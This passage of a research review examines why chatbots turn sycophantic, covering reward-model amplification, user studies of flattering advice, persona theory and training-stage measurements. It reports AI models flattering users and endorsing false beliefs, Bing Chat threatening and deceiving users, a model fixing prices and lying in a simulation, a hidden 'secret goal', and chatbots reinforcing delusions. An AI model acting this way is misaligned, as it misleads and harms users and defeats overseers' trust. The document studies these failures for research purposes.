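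Sharma and colleagues made a more direct comparison using 266 common misconceptions. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, and the two possible answers were a persuasive one that agreed and one that corrected the user. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The gap probably reflects detail as much as agreement, since the bare corrections gave no reasons. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters, five per pair and without internet access, also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

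None of these raters was the user who held the misconception, so the agreeing answers didn't flatter them. When they chose the false answer, it had presumably convinced them. This is a different fault from liking agreement, and expert raters with time to check facts would be fooled less often, but they might still enjoy being told they are right.

To find out how the scores affect behaviour, Sharma and colleagues had an earlier Claude model write up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. The more answers they had to choose from, the less often the chosen one adopted a wrong suggestion or repeated a poem's misattribution. Sycophancy fell further when they placed a request for truthful answers before the conversation that the reward model scored, so the ordinary scores had left some of it in place. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning,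 however, slanted feedback and repeated misattributions became more common. Training on approval can thus reduce one form of sycophancy while increasing another, so saying that RLHF causes sycophancy is too simple without explaining when agreement rises and when it falls.

### How a small preference grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an account of how training on human approval increases sycophancy. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does, which is false. A model's possible answers either agree with the user or correct them, and the paper examines how training changes the share that agree.

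First, comparisons become scores. Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, which is the σ formula given earlier. Read backwards, it converts raters' choices into a difference in reward. If raters pick the agreeing answer with probability p, then

reward gap = ln(p / (1 − p)).

An even split gives a gap of zero. If raters pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time, the gap is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5.

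Training then reweights the answers as in Lambert's formula. Shapira and colleagues write each answer's weight as exp(β × reward). Their β is the reciprocal of Lambert's and represents optimisation pressure, so a larger value means that training pushes harder towards high-reward answers.

Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 0.5 and every correction scores 0, which corresponds to 62 raters in 100 preferring the agreeing answer, and that β is 2. Each agreeing answer then gets a weight of exp(1), about 2.72, and each correction a weight of 1. If the model wrongly agreed with the user 30% of the time before training, the agreeing answers now have a total weight of 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82, against 0.70 for the corrections. The share of agreeing answers rises to 0.82/1.52, or about 54%.

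The result depends heavily on the starting rate. With the same preference and pressure, a model that initially agreed 1% of the time would end up agreeing only about 2.7% of the time.

| Agreement before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 2 | After, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 11% |
| 10% | 15% | 23% | 58% |
| 30% | 41% | 54% | 84% |

In this account, preference training multiplies a tendency the model already has, so it matters that models show some sycophancy before that training begins, as Sharma and colleagues found with Claude 2. Even the small effects in their data could grow this way. If raters favour agreement by 56 to 44, the reward gap is only 0.24, but it would raise agreement from 30% to 41% with β at 2, and to 83% with β at 10.

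### When the preference does not carry through

The example assumes that all agreeing answers get the same reward, but real answers vary. When they do, training increases agreement with a false belief exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(β × reward) than the other answers, with each answer weighted by how likely the model was to give it before training. Under weak pressure (small β), this amounts to comparing average rewards, while under strong pressure (large β), the few highest-scoring answers dominate the averages.

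Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually good, scores 5. The agreeing answers have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5. With β at 0.1, their average weight is also slightly higher, 1.11 against 1.06, so training increases agreement a little. With β at 1, the average weight is 2.7 for agreement and 15.7 for correction, so training moves the model towards correction. One excellent kind of correction can outweigh many mediocre ones, provided the model sometimes produces it. By the same arithmetic, an exceptionally seductive way of agreeing can move the model towards agreement.

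It is also not enough that raters choose agreement more often than not. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time, raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. Yet agreement's average reward is slightly lower than that of correction, because the few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

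λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections),

or zero if the corrections already have the larger average weight. In the worked example this comes to ½ × ln 2.72 = 0.5, exactly the advantage that the raters had given to agreement. Agreement then stays at 30%. It doesn't fall to zero, since the penalty only cancels what training would have added. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible while preventing the increase.

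The difficulty is recognising agreement, because a chatbot can endorse a belief through its choice of facts, and soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality. Training against an imperfect detector would also reward any agreement the detector missed. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite 2024 work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the score used to choose among a model's answers.

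In this account, a reward model that predicts human preferences perfectly can still make the chatbot sycophantic, because the preferences themselves are biased. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would only measure the bias more precisely. Balancing the dataset between political sides would not help either. If raters for progressive users favour progressive answers and raters for conservative users favour conservative ones, the reward model can learn from both groups to reward agreement.

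### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' published test set in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 correcting them, then scored all 128 with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Challenges produced slightly more of these cases than suggestions did. The share was similar for reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

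On most prompts, the scores favoured correction, so optimising for them should make a model less sycophantic there. Shapira and colleagues tested this by having a separate model write several answers to each prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on prompts where the scores favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This pattern also fits the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues had obtained with Claude 2's reward model. In a separate comparison, an open-source model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

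The figure of 30 to 40% is less secure than the direction of the effect. Shapira and colleagues produced the two kinds of answer by instructing the model either to support the user's view or to put accuracy first. The supportive answers may also have been more encouraging or less hedged, and the researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have favoured that style. Commercial reward models are often much larger than the ones they tested. Some of the questions also have no correct answer, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

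The mathematics also makes idealised assumptions, including unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can fit any pattern in them, and training that reaches its exact optimum. The simplest version also requires raters' choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model, which real choices may not do. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the raters are biased towards agreement but the fitted rewards are biased against it. They prove that the rewards still follow the raters' bias if that bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. Nobody outside the companies can check that condition for commercial chatbots, so the theory is more useful for explaining why agreement would rise or fall than for predicting by how much.

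It also leaves open why raters lean towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and mistake the false answer for the true one. They conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, and that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on independent judges' ratings. They have not tested this. If they are right, a thumbs-up button is a particularly risky source of training data, because the person pressing it is always the person who asked.

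### What users prefer

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people reacting to answers about their own conduct. They began by measuring how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and seven open-weight models, all of them at least a year old by now. The prompts were 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

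Their headline result, that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On the requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. The preprint with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives a rate for each model, from 77% to 94%, with an average of about 87%. The gap is therefore 48 points, and the models endorsed users more than twice as often as humans did. The figure of 49 matches the average of this gap and the results on the other two sets of prompts, 51% and 47%.

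Those two results are harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues chose the Reddit posts because readers had condemned the poster, which fixes the human rate at zero, and random verdicts would also have cleared half of the posters. They report no human rate for the harmful actions. Their comparison on advice is the strongest of the three, but it leaves out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected what the user had done, which made up 68% of the human replies and between 57% and 86% of each model's.

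Much of the measured sycophancy came from a lack of criticism in the models' replies. Across all replies, GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user about 19% of the time, compared with 12% for the humans, a modest gap. But the humans told the user they were wrong in 19% of their replies, while GPT-4o did so in fewer than 2%.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on 2,405 people to test how such answers affect the people who receive them. In the first two, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from the Reddit forum and read an answer that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In one dispute, a man announces his wife's pregnancy in the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot over eight turns.

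In the three experiments, participants who received support were 62%, 43% and 25% more convinced that they were right, and 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants in the imagined disputes wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. Making the tone warmer or more neutral made no difference to these judgments, and neither did telling people that a human had written the answer.

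The ratings matter most for the training explanation. Participants rated the supportive answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the first and third experiments they trusted the supportive chatbot 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A company might use reactions like these to train a reward model or choose between two versions of a product. Participants also seem not to have noticed the slant, and users are unlikely to rate a chatbot lower for flattery they don't recognize. In the live conversations, about 7% of those who had the supportive chatbot spontaneously called it objective or unbiased, close to the 8% among those who had the critical one.

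The experiments show that people think better of a chatbot that takes their side than of one that takes the other side, but not that they prefer flattery to an honest assessment. In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. They had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants must have had a reasonable case, and a chatbot that condemned them all deserved a lower rating from those people. They included no neutral chatbot, partly because they had found that readers often took neutral answers as approval. Each participant also saw only one kind of answer. A chatbot that weighed each case and sometimes disagreed with the user might be rated higher than either.

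### What companies choose to optimise

Some critics blame the companies rather than the raters. A company tracks how users rate answers and how often they come back, and releases the versions that do well. If flattery improves both figures, it will survive this process even though nobody at the company asked for it. Cheng and colleagues call this a perverse incentive, because the feature that harms users also keeps them engaged. They doubt that the market will correct it and propose that regulators require companies to test models for sycophancy before release. On this view, the chatbot does what its training rewarded, and the company is at fault for what it chose to reward. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback in the GPT-4o update, which fits this account.

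Some of the evidence suggests that companies can choose how sycophantic their models are. Models endorsed from 22% (Alibaba's Qwen) to 71% (DeepSeek) of the statements about harmful actions, so any pressure the developers share does not lead them all to the same result. Some remedies also look simple. According to Stanford (2026), the team found ways to modify models to make them less sycophantic, and even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

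The evidence that flattery is profitable is weaker. The 13% increase in people's willingness to return reflects intentions they stated after one exchange, and a user may change their mind if the chatbot supports them in a quarrel that ends a friendship. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with chatbots, cites a finding that conversations last longer when a chatbot endorses a user's delusions or gives them grand significance. This correlation could have another cause, since people who are deeply absorbed in a delusion may both write more and draw more endorsement from the chatbot. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, treats the risks that writers infer from product incentives as hypotheses to test and separates them from harms that researchers have observed.

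Engagement alone does not easily explain the behavior of the open models. A developer earns nothing when a stranger runs a downloaded model for an extra hour, yet on the requests for advice Meta's three Llama models endorsed users in 91 to 94% of their clear replies, about as often as GPT-4o and more often than Claude or Gemini. The engagement incentive may have affected them indirectly, if their developers copied methods and example answers from commercial products. But ordinary preference training would be enough to explain the result if raters like agreement and developers want high scores. Companies would still be responsible for choosing that method and keeping it once its effects were known, even if they were not trying to increase engagement.

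### Approval as a reward and as a goal

Even if the critics are right about the incentives, a chatbot trained under them may still have learned to pursue approval. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of RLHF, suggests that sycophancy may be "an artefact of helpfulness taken to the extreme", because assuming that the user is right makes an answer look more helpful. That could equally describe a model with a collection of agreeable habits or one that has learned to aim at seeming helpful. Shapira and colleagues' formula does not distinguish between the two, because it gives the probability of each answer without specifying how the network arrives at it.

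Their selection test is good evidence that sycophantic output doesn't require a goal. Keeping the highest-scoring of several answers doesn't change the model that wrote them, but this selection alone increased agreement on prompts where the scores were biased towards it.

The formula treats each prompt separately, but reinforcement learning changes a single network that answers every prompt, so what the network learns from one conversation can alter its behaviour in another. Sharma and colleagues' results may show this. Selecting answers with Claude 2's reward model reduced how often users' misattributions of poems were repeated, whereas reinforcement learning against the same reward model increased it. Perhaps the model had learned to be agreeable in other conversations and carried this over to poems, where the scores did not favour it. However, the two experiments began from different models,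 which alone could explain the difference. Even if agreeableness did carry over, it might have been a broad habit rather than a value.

One could easily mistake the effect of a reward for a goal. Suppose a developer penalises open agreement, and the chatbot starts giving warm praise and leaving out bad news instead. Answers that please raters without triggering the penalty keep their full reward, so continued training would make them more common whether or not the model was pursuing approval. The change would be better evidence of a goal if the subtler flattery also appeared in kinds of conversation that the new training had left out, where it had not been rewarded.

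## The case that chatbots copy characters from their training text

Training on approval can explain why a chatbot flatters people, but not why one would threaten them. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat swung between affection and hostility, and neither seemed designed to please. One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and that Bing Chat had started playing a bad one. This could also explain sycophancy, since the training text includes flatterers too.

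### Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft released a preview of the chatbot, which used a model from OpenAI, in its Bing search engine. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, its codename during development. After Marvin von Hagen posted its confidential rules on Twitter, it called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you". It told another user that it didn't care whether they were dead or alive. *AI #1* (Mowshowitz, 2023) collects many such exchanges, including one in which the chatbot threatened the philosopher Seth Lazar and then deleted the message.

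A user asked Bing where the new *Avatar* film was showing, and Bing replied that the film had not come out yet because it was still 2022. When the user objected, Bing replied, "Please trust me, I'm Bing, and I know the date," according to Vice's *Users Report Microsoft's 'Unhinged' Bing AI Is Lying, Berating Them*. When the user said that their phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that the phone was faulty. It also told them, "You have not been a good user."

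The declaration of love came in a long conversation with Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*. Roose asked Bing to imagine its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden side of a personality, and it listed destructive acts such as hacking and spreading propaganda before the message vanished. Later he asked for a secret, and Bing said it was in love with him. When he mentioned he was married, it insisted that he was not happily married and wanted Sydney. Bing also turned abusive with an Associated Press reporter, comparing the reporter to Hitler and claiming to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. Microsoft then limited users to five messages per chat and fifty per day.

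### Misaligned or half-trained

In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2023) was surprised by how poorly Microsoft and OpenAI had fine-tuned the model, since many of these failures seemed new or worse than ChatGPT's. He also raised a "scary hypothesis" that Bing Chat used a larger model than ChatGPT and that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. In support, he cited a paper he co-wrote, which found that larger models more often express a desire to gain resources or preserve their goals. Mowshowitz points out that expressing such a desire is very different from pursuing it.

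John Wentworth, another safety researcher, made a similar objection to Hubinger's examples. A model can write that it is thinking about ways to kill someone when none of its computation is about how to kill them. In Wentworth's view, a message would show real misalignment if it caused harm or if the model had optimised it to cause harm. Hubinger replied that he had meant only that the model did things Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did not want. Bing Chat clearly showed misalignment in this behavioural sense.

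The writer Gwern Branwen proposed a simpler cause, which Mowshowitz reprints and considers the most likely. In Branwen's account, Microsoft hurriedly fine-tuned an unfinished version of GPT-4 on sample dialogues and skipped preference training. ChatGPT had been public for only about two and a half months, too short a time for Microsoft to copy OpenAI's feedback methods. A model trained only to imitate can still imitate the whole range of characters in its training text. It matches the tone of the conversation, and each hostile reply becomes part of the text it continues, so the hostility builds. Bing could also search the web, where it found reports of its earlier hostile replies, which gave it more examples of Sydney to imitate.

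A Microsoft spokesperson said Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020, with earlier models (Fortune, 2023). When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing ran on an early version of it.

That the model lacked preference training is an inference, although Branwen later described it as confirmed. Branwen relies partly on a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing the model without further training. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* also reported a warning. A Microsoft manager had also given a detailed talk on making the model safe, covering fine-tuning and filters but never mentioning RLHF. On 1 March, Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive on the Bing team, wrote that the chatbot's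 new modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Branwen takes this as a hint that Microsoft had only recently added RLHF, but Parakhin could equally have been describing a new version of something Microsoft already did.

Parakhin's explanation of the hostility also involves imitation. He said that after many rude messages, the model lost track of who had said what and began predicting the user's next line instead of replying. Parakhin knew the system, but his explanation fits the *Avatar* quarrel less well, since that started with a question about cinemas.

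Hubinger's worry about model size is harder to assess. In November 2022, a user in India posted hostile replies from Sydney, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". If one of the earlier models wrote them, hostility did not require GPT-4. But Fortune could not authenticate the replies, and Microsoft did not identify the model that wrote them in its statement.

In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky thought Bing Chat was acting out "a kind of story it's seen before" more than pursuing goals it had developed through trial and error. He had no inside information and had not used it, and he adopted Branwen's guess about its training. He expected Microsoft to make it less strange fairly easily, but warned that this might falsely reassure people.

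### Why insults do not fit the approval account

Raters do not reward abuse, so preference training should make it rarer. If a model would insult a difficult user 1% of the time before this training, and a reward model scores the insult two points below a polite reply, training would cut the rate to about 0.02% under the formula that Shapira and colleagues use, with β at 2. Preference training explains the declarations of love only slightly better. Raters might like some affection, but few would reward a chatbot for repeatedly telling a married man that he doesn't love his wife.

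The approval account can therefore explain why ChatGPT was more polite than Bing Chat, if Branwen is right about the training, but it can't explain where the insults came from. The obvious source is the pretraining text, which contains many online arguments. Missing preference training also can't explain every case. Google trains Gemini on human feedback, and Gemini still told a user to die, so a model can apparently still play hostile characters after such training.

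### How a model could select a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, set out the general theory in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that predicting text well requires modelling the people in it. In one of their examples, a base model continues a story about Linda, who asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To write a plausible ending, the model has to keep track of what each wants and knows. Pretraining thus teaches the model to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

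According to the theory, training a model to give a particular answer to a request makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer that way. For instance, models trained to slip security flaws into code also began to express a wish to harm people. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this effect, presumably because writing insecure code on request isn't a sign of malice. If the theory is right, rewarding a chatbot for calling a weak poem brilliant would also make it more likely to flatter users in other ways, because people who give such praise are usually flatterers in general.

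More direct evidence of copying comes from a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues cite. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. Marks and colleagues also started an answer for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". The paperclip goal is a cliché of writing about AI takeover, and Claude's training probably never rewarded it. Sydney's threats may also have been copied from its training text.

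Some behaviour fits the theory less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that it does not, and then corrected itself, which few characters in any text do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a coherent assistant and failing, as an actor might when given contradictory stage directions. This is plausible, but the theory becomes hard to refute if every mistake a human would be unlikely to make counts as a poor performance. Its predictions about training are a better test.

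### Finding characters inside the network

If chatbots reuse characters from their training text, there should be traces of this in the network's internal activity. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way of looking for them. Starting from a written description of a trait such as sycophancy, an automated procedure produces prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The researchers record the network's activity during both kinds of answer and subtract the averages:

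persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

The result, the sycophancy vector, is a direction in the space of possible activity. When the researchers added it to the activity of two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, as the models generated text, the models became flattering. So the vector influences the behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

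They also used the vectors to predict the effects of training data. From a large collection of real chatbot conversations, they picked the samples that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector. Models trained on these samples became more sycophantic than models trained on random ones, and this generally held even after a language model had removed the openly sycophantic samples. Some of the samples that activated the vector were requests for romantic or sexual role-play, which suggests that a chatbot can learn sycophancy from playing an obliging character, without anyone rewarding it for endorsing a false claim.

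In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when such directions form, using 17 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. A base model does not follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex, who was evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous, and had the model continue with what Alex would do in a given situation. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early directions only roughly matched the later ones, with a similarity of about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means identical. Even so, adding them to the finished chatbot made it show more of the traits in its own answers. A direction found in text about a fictional Alex therefore affects how the assistant behaves, as one would expect if the assistant is built from the same materials as other characters. The main results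 also held for a second model, Apertus-8B.

Later training changed how strongly the directions worked. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impolite direction, probably because the example answers were polite. The evil and sycophantic directions didn't weaken until DPO. The result for the impolite direction complicates Branwen's explanation of Bing Chat, because it suggests that polite examples might have curbed the rudeness even without preference training. If Microsoft fine-tuned the model on old chatbot conversations, as Branwen guesses, the choice of examples may have mattered as much as the lack of preference training.

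The weaker sycophantic direction after DPO does not necessarily contradict the approval account. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how far an added vector pushes the model towards a trait, not how often the model shows the trait unprompted, so a model could become harder to push and still flatter more by default.

### How chatbots drift out of character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped a wider range of characters. They had three open chatbots, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, play 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and recorded their internal activity. In all three, the main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the default assistant. They therefore defined an "Assistant Axis", which runs from the average activity of the other roles to the activity of the assistant. When they shifted a model's activity away from the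 assistant end, it more readily claimed to be someone else. Alibaba's Qwen, told to act as an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. With larger shifts, the models' writing often became mystical and theatrical.

The models also moved along this axis without any such intervention. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The chatbots stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The researchers replayed the same user messages while keeping the model's activity from falling below its usual level on the axis. This time, Qwen hedged and no longer reinforced the user's delusion. The same restriction cut harmful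 answers to a set of role-play prompts by nearly 60% without reducing scores on four tests of ability.

This explanation is more specific than a weak habit or disconnected skills, and it could account for the delusion cases that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The model may have switched from playing the assistant, which can respond properly to psychosis, to playing a mystic, which encourages it. Lu and colleagues also found that the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis. Requests for practical help tended to bring the models back to the assistant character. Like the Brooks case, these findings count against a settled drive to affirm the user. The users were simulated, however, and none of the three chatbots was a frontier model.

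Drift is a poor explanation for everyday sycophancy. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested were sycophantic even in short factual exchanges, the kind of conversation in which Lu and colleagues' models stayed in character. The Assistant character itself therefore seems to be sycophantic, and the persona theory needs an explanation of why training selected it. One possible reason is that raters prefer agreement. The two accounts can then both be true, with pretraining text providing the obliging character and raters' approval making it the default.

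### A character can have goals

A chatbot that is playing a role may still have goals. Linda's colleague wants the job, and a good author would have him pursue it by whatever means the plot allowed. Marks and colleagues readily attribute goals and beliefs to the Assistant, though they are more cautious about doing so for the network that produces it. They mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. Even if the Assistant was a character, it adapted its methods to that goal.

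One commenter on Hubinger's post imagined a future model with free access to the internet writing that it was thinking about ways to kill someone. Its next actions would have to fit what it had written, so the danger to the victim might be much the same even if the model was only acting. Karnofsky likewise noted that acting out a story could be dangerous. Under the persona account, the values in question therefore belong to the character rather than the network. An unintended desire for approval would still be value misalignment even if the model had copied it from a novel.

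Whether a goal belongs to a character or to the underlying model still matters for predicting what the system will do. A character's goal should disappear when the character does, so developers might remove it by making the model play a different character. A goal of the underlying model would survive that change and could influence every character the model played.

### Telling a role from a goal of the underlying model

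Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities for how the network relates to the Assistant character. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent, often drawn as a monster called a *shoggoth*, that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. Between them is the *router*, a simple mechanism that selects which character to play. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters wanted it.

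Adapting to circumstances is one sign that a chatbot has a goal, but it cannot separate these possibilities, because a well-written character adapts too. A better test is to change the character and see whether the aim remains. Researchers could have a sycophantic model play a blunt critic, a narrator or a character who dislikes the user. If the flattery belongs to the Assistant, it should mostly vanish. If the model still steered these characters towards winning the user's approval, for example by making the critic relent, that would point to a goal beneath the role. If the model tended to change character when the user became displeased, and to settle on whichever one restored their good mood, that would point to a router.

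An informal trial tested whether Bing Chat would act on its threats. A commenter on Hubinger's post suggested telling the chatbot that reading a particular actor's name would drive the user to suicide, then provoking it. Another person tried this in about five conversations. Bing was often annoyed and sometimes angry, and it ended most of the conversations, but it never wrote the name. A character who meant its threats could easily have carried them out by writing it. Five conversations are weak evidence, though, and the model may have been following an instruction not to write the name.

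Marks and colleagues report a more careful experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their prompt, a user promises to flip a coin and give the model a harmless dice problem if it lands heads, or a request for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue *the user's* text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, the model generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each outcome about half the probability.

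The Assistant was not speaking in that message, so its preferences had affected text outside its own lines. The underlying model may have adopted those preferences, but Marks and colleagues think the Assistant's traits may instead have leaked into everything the model writes, or the model may have learned to write stories in which events suit the Assistant. They do not think the result settles the matter. A similar test for sycophancy would have the model write the user's next message after the Assistant had given an unwelcome but accurate answer. If these imaginary users were unusually grateful, leakage could still explain it. Leakage would be a less plausible explanation if the model found new ways to win over a real user while playing a character with no interest in being liked.

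## At which stage of training sycophancy appears

Developers train chatbots in stages, so testing a model after each stage can help compare these explanations. If sycophancy comes from imitating text, it should appear in base models, or during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns which character to play. If it comes from rewarding approval, most of the increase should occur during preference training, although in Shapira and colleagues' formula this training can only multiply agreement that is already present. If chatbots have learned a goal, the expected timing is less clear. Greenblatt blames reinforcement learning, which would put the change late in training, but a base model could also imitate a character who wants to please.

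### An early disagreement

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, gave Anthropic's models short biographies followed by a question. In one, a researcher called Alice disagrees with the claim that most recent work on text generation is on the wrong track, then asks whether the assistant agrees with the claim. Large models strongly preferred Alice's answer. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and even models without RLHF agreed with her.

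The blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (2023). A model unaffected by the user's views would agree with them half the time. The base model davinci agreed 53.7% of the time, and its successor davinci-002 agreed 53.5% of the time. A commenter with access to the base version of GPT-4 reported 56.7% for that model. Two models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

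One of the Anthropic authors suggested that the two analyses had used different statistics, so nostalgebraist recalculated the results with Anthropic's, and they hardly changed. Restoring a phrase that Anthropic had put at the start of each answer moved the figures by only a few points. Another reader suspected that Anthropic's base models had already learned from polite sample dialogues, but Perez said they had not. In 2023 Wei and colleagues also found sycophancy in the larger base versions of Google's PaLM. The difference between companies' base models may therefore be real, perhaps because of their pretraining text, which none of the three companies had published.

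### Three open models, stage by stage

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers had released a *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the model) after each main stage of training. Their SycEval score is how often a model drops a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after a rebuttal, which may cite an invented paper. Their opinion test uses Perez and colleagues' biographies. Their ELEPHANT score reflects how often a model comforts users, avoids direct advice or accepts doubtful premises.

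In all nine combinations of model and test, the fine-tuned checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoint's. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Five of the nine results show how much the pattern varies (scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic).

| Test and model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
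|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled SmolLM3's ELEPHANT score. Its SycEval score ended lower than it started, but the decrease happened during an extra round of training on reasoning text before fine-tuning. After that round, SmolLM3 gave in to only 24.5% of rebuttals, and fine-tuning then more than doubled that rate.

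OLMo 3's opinion score rose by 11.7 points in its final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which was more than the combined increase from fine-tuning and preference training. Rewards for solving mathematics problems don't obviously encourage a model to share a user's politics, and Yang and colleagues could not look for the cause in the training answers because developers release only the prompts and rewards for this stage. Their results are evidence against preference training being the main source of sycophancy in these models, but they don't show that sycophancy stops developing once fine-tuning ends.

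The 92% figure also overstates the importance of fine-tuning on the opinion test, where a model with no leaning would score 50%. Measured from 50%, OLMo 3's fine-tuned checkpoint leaned towards the user only 68% as much as the final model did. Averages can also hide changes. On the Reddit posts where readers had condemned the poster, preference training made OLMo 3 comfort the poster more often (88% of replies, up from 74%) but accept the poster's framing less often (71%, down from 88%).

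The base models' scores are the least reliable. On ELEPHANT, a language model rated only 15 to 48% of their answers as coherent and relevant. When a base model changes its answer on SycEval, its first answer may have been unstable from the start.

### Influence and confidence

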